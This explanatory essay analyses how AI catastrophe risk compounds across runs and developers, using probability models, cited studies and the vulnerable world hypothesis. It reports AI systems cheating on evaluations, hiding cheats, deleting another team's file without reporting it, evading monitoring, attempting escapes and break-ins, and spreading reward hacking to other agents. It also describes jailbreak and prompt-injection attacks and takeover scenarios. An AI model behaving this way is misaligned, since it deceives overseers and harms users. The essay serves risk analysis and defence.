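Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 19% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The naive formula gives a 63% risk over 100 attempts. With the shutdown rule, the risk is 1/(19 + 1), or 5%, even if the AI systems would otherwise keep trying forever. This 5% assumes that some system makes a competent attempt, so the company multiplies it by the probability that any of them does to get the overall risk.

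The risk therefore depends heavily on how often a company notices failed attempts. If it caught only 1% of them, the risk would be 50%. Clymer and colleagues add that attempts are not really independent, since an AI system that fails unnoticed may learn how the safeguards work and do better next time. They suggest giving a model many practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

The shutdown rule also doesn't work if many systems act at once. If 100 systems made simultaneous attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the total risk would return to 63%, because the company would have no time to react between the first attempt and the last. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat coordinated attacks as a separate problem. They suggest that developers monitor communication between AI systems and estimate how likely the systems are to coordinate without being noticed.

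Few companies are likely to follow such a strict rule. OpenAI, for example, let its hacking test continue after the alert in June 2026 and resumed it three days after the server crash in July. Noticing a problem lowers the hazard only if people then change something that matters.

The same reasoning applies across separate runs and separate companies, but the effect is weaker. A company that catches its model in a failed attempt can shut down every copy of that model, but it cannot shut down a rival's. The rival's hazard falls only if the company reports what happened and the rival acts on it. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement, which shows that this can work, although OpenAI published only after a break-in had succeeded.

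### Risk per century

Philosophers have applied the same mathematics to humanity's whole future, with centuries in place of runs. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, argues in *The Precipice* that people should aim for *existential security*. *What is existential security*, an essay that quotes the book at length, gives Ord's definition as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an irreversible collapse or dystopia.

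Ord imagines holding the risk at 1% per century. Humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has existed so far. If people instead reduced the risk by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of surviving forever would be about 90.46%, roughly the same as the chance of surviving ten centuries at a constant 1% risk.

These steady reductions may be easier than they sound. Some measures, such as better institutions or a better understanding of the risks, keep working for many centuries, so a constant effort could keep reducing the risk. Ord also suggests that the number of dangerous technologies left to discover may be limited. Both ideas apply to AI, because a good alignment method could protect every later model, and runs would stop becoming more dangerous if capability reached a ceiling.

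*What is existential security* points out that the risk need not keep falling if the future is finite. With a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year, and a trillion years until the last stars die, the total would be only about 1%. A low constant risk can also be mistaken for safety. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ord guesses that natural disasters such as asteroid impacts carry an existential risk of about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity had an 82% chance of surviving its first 2,000 centuries. That survival is little evidence about dangers that people have only just created.

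Larger constant risks make long-term survival very unlikely. The *Stern Review*, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another online essay, calculates that at this rate humanity would have roughly a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that people have good grounds for expecting the risk to fall far enough. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a constant risk of *r* per century. Humanity can then expect (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is nearly a thousand if *r* is 0.1% but only four if *r* is 20%. People who think the present risk is that high and still hope for a very long future have to believe that humanity is in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that leads to lasting safety.

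Thorstad argues that this period would have to be short and the later risk extremely low. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two dangerous centuries, an 11% chance of getting through ten and about one chance in 70,000 of getting through fifty. Thorstad says that someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend should do everything possible to survive, while someone who faces it for a year might as well enjoy the time left.

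Even a short time of perils may include many AI runs. Two years at the 2026 pace would include about 116 flagship releases, so the risk per run would still have to be very low to keep the total risk low.

Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting safety after the dangerous period too vague. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united and more patient. Thorstad replies that two countries each contain more than 15% of the world's population, and several others at least 5%. Uniting the world would give these countries' governments at most twenty times as many people to protect, and so make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to them, but the argument requires a much bigger change. Thorstad adds that the destructive technology behind today's risk is likely to keep advancing, which by itself suggests that the risk will rise. Thorstad deliberately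 sets aside the idea that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period.

One economic argument for optimism is that people should become willing to spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that existential risk per year could then rise for a while and later fall towards zero, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar theory about pollution. In their illustrative simulation, humanity faces a 0.1% risk per year today and has about a 65% chance of surviving for ever.

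Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this model, by Aschenbrenner alone, in which consumption drove the risk. Thorstad thinks that most of the danger from AI and engineered pathogens comes from technology itself, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. In the 2024 version, the hazard rises directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism.

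Thorstad's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model assumes society spends the best possible amount on safety. Each country bears the cost of its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so countries are likely to spend too little. The same is true of companies that pay for safety research and share the results with competitors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that with worse policy, faster technological progress could raise the total risk instead of lowering it. In their model, the hazard falls because people choose to keep giving up some consumption for safety as the technology becomes more dangerous, not merely because time passes or technology improves.

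## Whether developers' failures are independent

Two runs are *independent* if learning that one caused a catastrophe would not change the probability that the other does. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate risks. This no longer holds when failures have a common cause. If two companies train their models by the same flawed method and one model fails, there is strong reason to expect the other to fail too. The total risk over many runs therefore depends on both the risk per run and how the failures are connected.

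### Three models with the same average risk

Suppose that, before the first of 100 runs, the best estimate is that each run carries a 1% risk. That estimate could arise in at least three ways.

Every run might be a separate gamble, in which case the total risk is the familiar 63%.

Alternatively, all the developers might rely on one training method that has a 1% chance of always leading to catastrophe and a 99% chance of never doing so. Every run would then have the same outcome, so the total risk would be 1% whether there was one run or a million.

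Or all the runs might share one true failure rate that nobody knows. Once the rate is fixed, the runs are independent. A Beta(1, 99) distribution, which gives a weight to every possible rate, is a convenient way to describe the uncertainty. Its average is 1%, with an even chance that the rate is below 0.7% and about a 5% chance that it is above 3%. Someone who started with no opinion about the rate and then watched 98 safe runs would hold exactly this belief. The chance that *n* runs all pass safely is the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over the possible rates, which works out as

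99/(99 + *n*)

For 100 runs this is 99/199, or just under 50%, so the total risk is about 50%.

| Source of the 1% risk | Total after 10 runs | After 100 runs | After 1,000 runs | Risk of run 101 if the first 100 were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gambles | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 1% |
| Unknown shared rate | 9.2% | 50% | 91% | 0.5% |
| Possible flaw in a shared method | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

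If the world could survive catastrophes and carry on, every row would average one catastrophe over 100 runs. A common cause concentrates the same average number of catastrophes in fewer possible histories. With the shared method, 99 out of 100 histories contain no catastrophe and the remaining one contains 100.

Uncertainty about a shared rate lowers the total risk because a decrease in the rate raises the chance of survival more than an equal increase lowers it. In the earlier example, the shared rate was equally likely to be zero or 2%. Compared with a rate known to be 1%, a rate of zero raises the chance of surviving 100 runs from 37% to 100%, while a rate of 2% lowers it only to 13%. The chance of surviving *n* runs, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is a convex function of *p*, so by Jensen's inequality its average over several possible rates is higher than its value at the average rate. This holds for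 any uncertainty about the rate, as long as there is more than one run.

Uncertainty about the rate lowers the total only if the runs share that rate. If each run had its own unknown rate, unrelated to the others, the total would be 63% again. Known differences between developers don't lower the total either. If 50 runs carried no risk and the other 50 carried 2% each, the total would be 63.6%, slightly more than if all 100 carried 1%.

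The risk is probably partly shared among developers and partly separate. Suppose half of the 1% comes from a possible flaw in a common method and half from each developer's own mistakes. The total over 100 runs is then about 40%. Even if nine-tenths of the risk is shared, the total is about 10%, because the separate part still compounds. So the argument for compounding doesn't need full independence, and a critic who claims the total is around 1% has to show that almost none of the risk is separate.

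### What a clean record can show

If the runs share an unknown rate, every safe run is evidence that the rate is low. In the Beta(1, 99) case, the hazard after *k* safe runs is 1/(100 + *k*), so it halves after 100 safe runs. By this reasoning, people should worry less about the next frontier model because companies have already released dozens without a catastrophe.

However, the inference assumes that the next model is like the earlier ones. A flaw in a shared training method might do no harm until models become capable enough to act on it. In that case, the method would pass every early test and then fail for several developers at about the same level of capability. The earlier safe runs would have been very weak evidence that the method was safe for more capable models.

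The record is also biased, because nobody observes the worlds in which a failure was decisive. Suppose half of all possible worlds have a 0.1% risk per run and the other half have a 10% risk. After 50 runs, about 95% of the low-risk worlds survive and about 0.5% of the high-risk ones do. Survivors in both kinds of world see the same record of 50 safe runs. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people will therefore tend to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

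The natural reply is that survivors are about 185 times as common in the low-risk worlds, so a survivor should still think they probably live in one. Philosophers disagree about whether this reply works, which depends on how one should reason about one's own existence. Near misses avoid much of the problem because people survive to observe them in both high-risk and low-risk worlds. AI developers have had near misses, given the break-ins during their 2026 hacking tests.

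### Evidence that developers could fail together

Frontier developers build their models in much the same way. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. They pre-train on overlapping collections of text and then use reinforcement learning. If this method tends to produce a particular flaw, we would expect to see that flaw in every company's models.

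Cheating looks like such a flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic all took banned shortcuts in AISI's hacking tests. The models admitted to wrongdoing in fewer than half of the cases when testers later questioned them.

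Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 frontier models on 23 hacking tasks and checked all 1,518 attempts individually. With no instruction against cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. The models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers in the test's files. Kouremetis then added a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. This cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four.

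These results establish that developers share a weakness, but not that their models fail on the same tasks. Twenty-two models could each cheat on a third of their tasks, with each model's cheating on a given task independent of the others'. To find out whether failures coincide, researchers have to compare models item by item.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same ordinary mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and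 this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The separately written programs in the aviation research failed together for a similar reason. If dangerous situations are also the difficult ones, developers' failures may become less independent as models improve.

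Copying may also cause different developers' models to share flaws. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models that it had made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on the outputs of its own R1, which passed R1's habits to models built on two other companies' work. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model express a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model then expressed the same preference, and misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models, so it should matter mostly within families of related models. Distillation between unrelated models can still pass on any flaw that is visible in the outputs.

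Attacks can also carry over from one developer's models to another's. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open models to find strings of apparent gibberish that made a model comply with harmful requests. They then tried the same strings on commercial models that they could not inspect. The attack succeeded on about two-thirds of the requests to Google's PaLM 2 but about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. It worked particularly well on OpenAI's models, and the researchers suggested this was because Vicuna, one of the open models used to find the strings, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

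In 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan organised a public contest that tested 22 agents' resistance to 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that every agent failed at least once in every category. No developer had therefore solved the problem, but different attacks may have beaten different agents.

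A failure can spread between agents even if they started with no flaw in common. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Agents working alone rarely cheated, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the agents had been independent, the two figures would have been about equal. These were experimental teams, but agents from different companies increasingly do business with one another, and failures might spread between them too.

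### How insurers see the problem

Insurers have a financial reason to study shared causes of failure, because many claims at once can bankrupt them, a danger they call *accumulation risk*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study by insurers and AI researchers, lists several sources of this risk for AI agents.

Their best-known figure is that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind about 80% of deployments. A flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every product built on it. An insurer would then face thousands of connected losses, but in the compounding argument this would be the failure of a single run, because the per-deployment risk already includes all use of a model. The 80% figure is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's failures tend to occur together.

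Trout and colleagues' category of universal vulnerabilities bears more directly on whether developers' failures are independent. It includes poisoned data that gets into every developer's training and *jailbreaks* (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that work on all models. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has lasted or caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues think a shared flaw has less time to cause harm because companies rebuild much of the technology every few months. They also point out that most businesses that build on one developer's model keep a second developer's model as a backup. The backup only helps much if the two developers' failures are at least partly independent.

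The insurers have not quantified the correlation. For now they protect themselves by refusing to cover large failures of the companies that supply the models, and by capping most policies at tens of millions of dollars. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody is working to model or track correlated failures across populations of AI agents.

### How much developers differ

The evidence for a large separate component comes from how differently the models behave. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

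Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

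| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact order is uncertain. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But chance cannot explain a nearly eightyfold gap between the top and bottom of the table. Companies follow similar recipes, but their own choices evidently still make a large difference. Results also vary within a company. Google's two models in the table are almost as far apart as the best and worst developers, and Anthropic's newer Opus cheats less than a third as often as the older one.

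These percentages measure how often models cheat in ways that lose somebody a file or invalidate a test result, not the risk of catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe, a model would also need dangerous abilities and access to something important, and the safeguards around it would have to fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models, may be less dangerous than a stronger model that cheats less. The scenarios also give agents opportunities to cheat, so the rates may be higher than in daily use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely exaggerated their success in about 2% and severely evaded monitoring in about another 2%. Gray Swan counts different behaviours, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

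Cheating may still be a warning sign. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A developer whose models ignore boundaries in half of all runs has also failed to fix, or chosen not to fix, a problem that its competitors have largely solved, which is some evidence of how it would handle a worse one.

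It is weak evidence, though, because a developer can be careless about one danger and careful about another. Gray Swan also tests resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models did best on that test. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 2.3% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of failing at least once in 15 different attacks.

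Different rates also don't prove that failures are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra might cheat only in situations where every other model cheats too, in which case the failures would overlap as much as the rates allow. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so researchers could look for such an overlap. At least for cheating, the different rates do rule out the extreme case in which one shared method alone determines whether models fail.

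### The least careful developer

If the risk of catastrophe varies even roughly as much as cheating does, we can learn little about the total risk from the average developer. Suppose five developers each do 20 independent runs. Four of them have a risk of 0.01% per run, and the fifth has a risk of 1%. That gap is slightly wider than the one between the best and worst models on Gray Swan's cheating test.

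| Change | Total risk over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9% |
| The four careful developers eliminate their risk | 18.2% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 10.3% |
| The careless developer matches the other four | 1.0% |

The careless developer does a fifth of the runs but accounts for about 96% of the expected number of catastrophes. If the other four achieved perfect safety, they would lower the total by less than one percentage point. They could do far more good by sharing what they know with the careless developer, if it would use it. Competition may discourage them from sharing, and it may also reward the careless developer for saving money on safety.

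The argument starts with a risk floor, the risk that even the most competent developer cannot remove. But even if that developer's risk were zero, the total across developers could be high, and in this example nearly all of it would be reducible. Someone who thinks the floor is negligible can therefore still worry about compounding, as long as they expect at least one frontier developer to stay well above it.

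The example assumes that the careless developer's models are as capable as the others'. If they were a year or two behind, they might not be dangerous yet, and the world might have learned how to handle such models by the time they became dangerous. The risk would be greatest if a leading developer were also the least careful.

### Failing at the same time

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of producing a model that escapes control. If their failures share a common cause, it is less likely that at least one model escapes, but more likely that all five do, than if the failures were independent.

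| How the risk arises | At least one developer fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 41% | 0.001% |
| Half shared | 28% | 5% |
| Entirely shared | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, there is a 5% chance of a flaw that affects all five developers, and the rest of each developer's 10% risk comes from its own mistakes. Compared with independent risks, the chance of at least one failure is about a third lower, but the chance that all five fail is 5,000 times as high.

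Which column matters depends on what a single failure does. If one escaped model is enough to cause a catastrophe, shared risks are better, because they make it less likely that at least one developer fails. If sound models can detect or contain a rogue one, independent risks are better, because other developers are more likely to still have sound models when one developer's goes wrong. Independence is also better if companies use one developer's model to check another's, since a checker with the same blind spot will miss the mistake.

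## Whether one failure is decisive and one success protects

Suppose one developer's AI escapes control while four other developers still have safe systems. Those systems might find the rogue AI and shut it down, or they might be too late. The fourth premise of the compounding argument is that some failures would be decisive and that no earlier success would make later failures harmless. Both claims depend largely on whether destroying is easier than protecting when both sides have similar AI.

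### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care, and notes that people cannot un-invent a technology.

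Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one. Hundreds of people would then probably have destroyed at least one city each, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but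 thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Most people could survive such an event and rebuild, so the hypothesis could be true even if no failure were decisive. Bostrom also describes a stricter version, about extinction or permanent ruin, which is closer to the premise required for the compounding argument.

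Two of Bostrom's historical cases show how similar mistakes can have different consequences. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. In 1954 physicists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not add to the yield. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The physicists survived to correct their mistake, but nobody would have survived to correct the calculation about the atmosphere if it had been wrong.

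Bostrom then supposes that the physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would build one first. Competition can therefore lead a careful project to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse.

### AI projects as draws from an urn

In Bostrom's urn, each ball is a technology that the whole world draws collectively. A later argument about AI treats each *project* as a separate draw. It began as a reader's reply to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar about whether Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should merge. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

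The reader argued that every AGI project draws from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems, so more projects mean more chances of drawing a misaligned one, even if the projects do not race one another. Racing would make this worse because developers would cut corners, which would increase the share of misaligned systems, and would draw more often. The reader wanted a tightly controlled process in which people inspect each system, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and draw again only when they are confident of the result.

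Treating projects as separate draws assumes their failures are at least partly independent. The reader said only that the draws were "somewhat independent", which is enough for the argument.

The argument also holds only if a misaligned system can do more harm than an aligned one can prevent. The reader claimed that if some actors tried to destroy humanity and others, similarly equipped, tried to protect it, humanity would lose. On this view, having an aligned system three months before someone else builds a misaligned one would not help much.

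The reader gave several reasons:

- People die easily and permanently, whereas AI systems can be copied and restored.
- People care so much about their own lives and their families that an AI could gain power by threatening a fairly small number of them.
- Assassins have killed about 8% of US presidents in office, and terrorists often succeed.
- Biotechnology and autonomous weapons seem to help attackers more than defenders.

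The figures on assassination and terrorism are weak evidence. The 8% is the share of presidents who were assassinated, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and the US government survived every assassination. The reader guessed that an attempted terrorist attack kills between half a person and ten people on average. These cases show that attackers can kill particular people despite heavy protection, but humanity is a much larger target. The reader conceded that killing everyone with current technology would be hard, and relied more on the danger of extortion.

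Biotechnology is a better example. Bostrom argues that if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Both attacks take the same effort, but the pathogen spreads by itself, so defenders have to stop every attack of this kind or contain it quickly.

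The dispute is partly about the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which says that people with aligned AI could keep their share of influence by copying any strategy a misaligned AI used to gain it. The assumption is plausible for making money or building factories, but much less plausible for starting a pandemic, because releasing a second pathogen would not protect anyone from the first.

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, worries that unsafe AGI may be considerably easier to build than safe AGI, so that very many people could build it before anyone had a safe version. Large organisations made most of the progress in machine learning, but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal also describes a case in which safe AGI comes first but doesn't have enough of a defensive advantage to protect people from the unsafe systems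 that follow. The safe system would then need to hold off many later developers, including some that nobody was watching.

### Whether one good project can save the rest

Davidson replied that it was also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch", even though one bad apple might spoil it. A single responsible developer could find a scalable alignment method and share it. It could also produce compelling experimental evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes, or show that safe development can be commercially viable. Other companies could then no longer use the excuse that safety was impossible.

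The reader gave the alignment method about a 75% chance of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk if it were achieved, compared with 30% for the evidence and 20% for the safe practices. The reader mainly doubted whether a company would give its competitors knowledge as valuable as the alignment method, because companies had shared little safety research that was useful for products. The reader said that if the evidence led the government to stop other companies from building more capable models, that would already be a form of central control. If it led companies to slow down voluntarily, the world might gain only one to three years before others caught up.

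Davidson thought a company could help even without sharing its method. It could use its aligned AI to test whether other companies' systems were aligned, or prove to customers that its own AI was aligned. The reader expected that fewer than 500 people, perhaps none, could check such a proof. Davidson answered that many people could rely on a government institute or regulator that had checked it, and that customers would have a selfish reason to prefer an AI that would not turn against them.

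After companies released models that blatantly lied to users, Davidson and the reader returned to the question of customers. The reader had become somewhat more pessimistic because people, including the reader, had switched to these models for their abilities. Davidson agreed and had also grown more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

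One of Davidson's examples illustrates the disagreement. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than a single project with a 40% chance of solving it. If one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, the single project is better, because it has a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the five projects, three of which have failed, have none. If one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, the five projects are better because they are certain to be safe. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, so the better choice depends on how often two aligned systems could contain three misaligned ones.

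Davidson thought that one good project would outweigh one bad one "by a large margin" at the AI capabilities of late 2024 and for a few years afterwards, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI became superhuman, because AI might then be able to design weapons that could end the world. If so, a protective success has to come early, or at least spread before the balance changes.

### If either a failure or a success can end the risk

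A simple model combines the two views. Each run has a probability *b* of being a decisive failure and a probability *g* of being a protective success, which makes all later failures harmless. Otherwise it changes nothing and another run follows. Catastrophe happens at run *k* only if the earlier *k* − 1 runs all changed nothing, so its probability is (1 − *b* − *g*)^(*k* − 1) × *b*. Adding this up over all possible runs gives an eventual risk of

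*b*/(*b* + *g*)

The same formula applies to a company that shuts down all its AI systems after the first attempt it catches. If *b* is 1% and *g* is 10%, the eventual risk is 1/11, or about 9%, no matter how many runs there could have been. The table keeps *b* at 1% and varies *g*.

| Chance of a protective success per run | Risk after 10 runs | After 100 runs | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
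| 0.1% | 9.5% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The possibility of a protective success makes a large difference only if *g* is at least as large as *b*. A critic of the compounding argument therefore has to show that protection is at least as likely as disaster, not merely possible.

The number of developers does not appear in the formula. Ten developers would reach either a decisive failure or a protective success about ten times sooner than one, but the odds of which came first would be the same, because extra draws from the urn bring more good balls as well as more bad ones. This is a serious objection to the urn argument, but it assumes that adding developers leaves *b* and *g* unchanged. If competition doubled *b* to 2% and halved *g* to 5%, the eventual risk would be 29%.

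The eventual risk also depends on the mix of developers. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of a decisive failure per run and a 10% chance of a protective success. Working alone, it would face an eventual risk of about 1%. Then suppose a careless developer joins and does half the runs, with a 1% chance of a decisive failure and no chance of a protective success. The average chance per run becomes 0.55% for a decisive failure and 5% for a protective success, and the eventual risk rises to about 10%.

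The model also assumes that protection works immediately, but companies would need time to adopt a new method and governments would need time to agree on rules. At the 2026 pace of roughly one flagship release every six days, a three-month delay would allow about 14 more runs. With a 1% risk on each, the eventual risk in the original example would rise from 9% to about 21%.

Protection might also be temporary. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when a dangerous technology appears and closing when people can afford to defend against it. A later technology could open a new vulnerability and make the runs dangerous again. A success that protects people from today's models may therefore not be protective in the formula's sense.

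### If the first developer settles the outcome

Another model came from a 2026 exchange about *marginal risk*, the risk that one developer adds to the risk the others already create. In *Marginal risk is BS*, the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should naively be three to ten times lower than the total. A reader replied with a case in which the marginal risk would be far lower than that.

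Each of several developers has an 80% chance of reaching *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. Whichever gets there first settles the world's fate. There is a 10% chance that its system is aligned, in which case it prevents any later disaster, and a 90% chance that it kills everyone. With *N* developers, the total risk is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2^*N*)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one developer reaches that point. The risk is 72% for one developer, 86.4% for two and 89.3% for three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, and the total cannot exceed 90%, however many developers there are.

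Krueger accepted the correction. A later footnote to the post says that some of the risk is overdetermined, because if two AIs would each have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. It also says that developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology, but that extra developers intensify competition.

The small marginal risk in this example comes mainly from the high probabilities, not from the assumption that an aligned system protects everyone. To separate the two effects, the table adds a case in which alignment protects nobody. In that case, each developer independently has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence, and a misaligned system is always fatal. The table also shows both cases with a 99% chance of alignment.

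| Developers | 10% aligned, first settles | 10% aligned, no protection | 99% aligned, first settles | 99% aligned, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 72% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| Two | 86.4% | 92.2% | 0.96% | 1.6% |
| Three | 89.3% | 97.8% | 0.99% | 2.4% |

When misalignment is likely, a third developer adds little risk whether or not the first success protects against other developers' failures, because the world is probably doomed already. When misalignment is unlikely, three developers pose almost exactly three times the risk of one if success doesn't protect, but only about a quarter more than one if it does. Whether success protects should therefore matter most to people who think developers are fairly competent.

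In the model, the first developer's quality matters much more than the number of developers. Raising the chance of alignment from 10% to 20% would lower the risk with three developers by about ten percentage points, over three times as much as removing one developer. A commenter on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argued similarly, without a calculation, that if AI is likely to take over, or if the step from human to superhuman ability is small, the important factor is the quality of the project that gets there first.

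But a third developer could make everyone hurry. If that cut the chance of alignment from 10% to 5%, the total risk would be 94%, and the third developer would have added about eight percentage points instead of three.

The model's boldest assumption is that the first system to arrive determines the outcome. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes this as one possibility among several. If AI started to improve itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. But if progress ran into bottlenecks, competitors would soon catch up and existing governments would carry on. The model would then be wrong about both failure and success, because a misaligned first system would face rivals and an aligned one would be unable to stop later developers.

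Davidson and Hadshar would rather prevent any project from gaining that much power. They suggest outside oversight of the leading project and cheap access for others to models nearly as good as its best. They also suggest making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. If these measures worked, no developer could protect the world alone, and protection would have to come from shared methods or from governments. The model also omits catastrophes before superintelligence, such as one caused by a terrorist using a weaker AI system.

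### Failures the world survives

Most failures are neither decisive nor protective. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport treats the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as typical of the harm to expect if AI companies continue as they are: "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". If he is right, premise 4 is false for systems like today's, and compounding would lead to a growing number of damaging accidents but not the end of civilisation.

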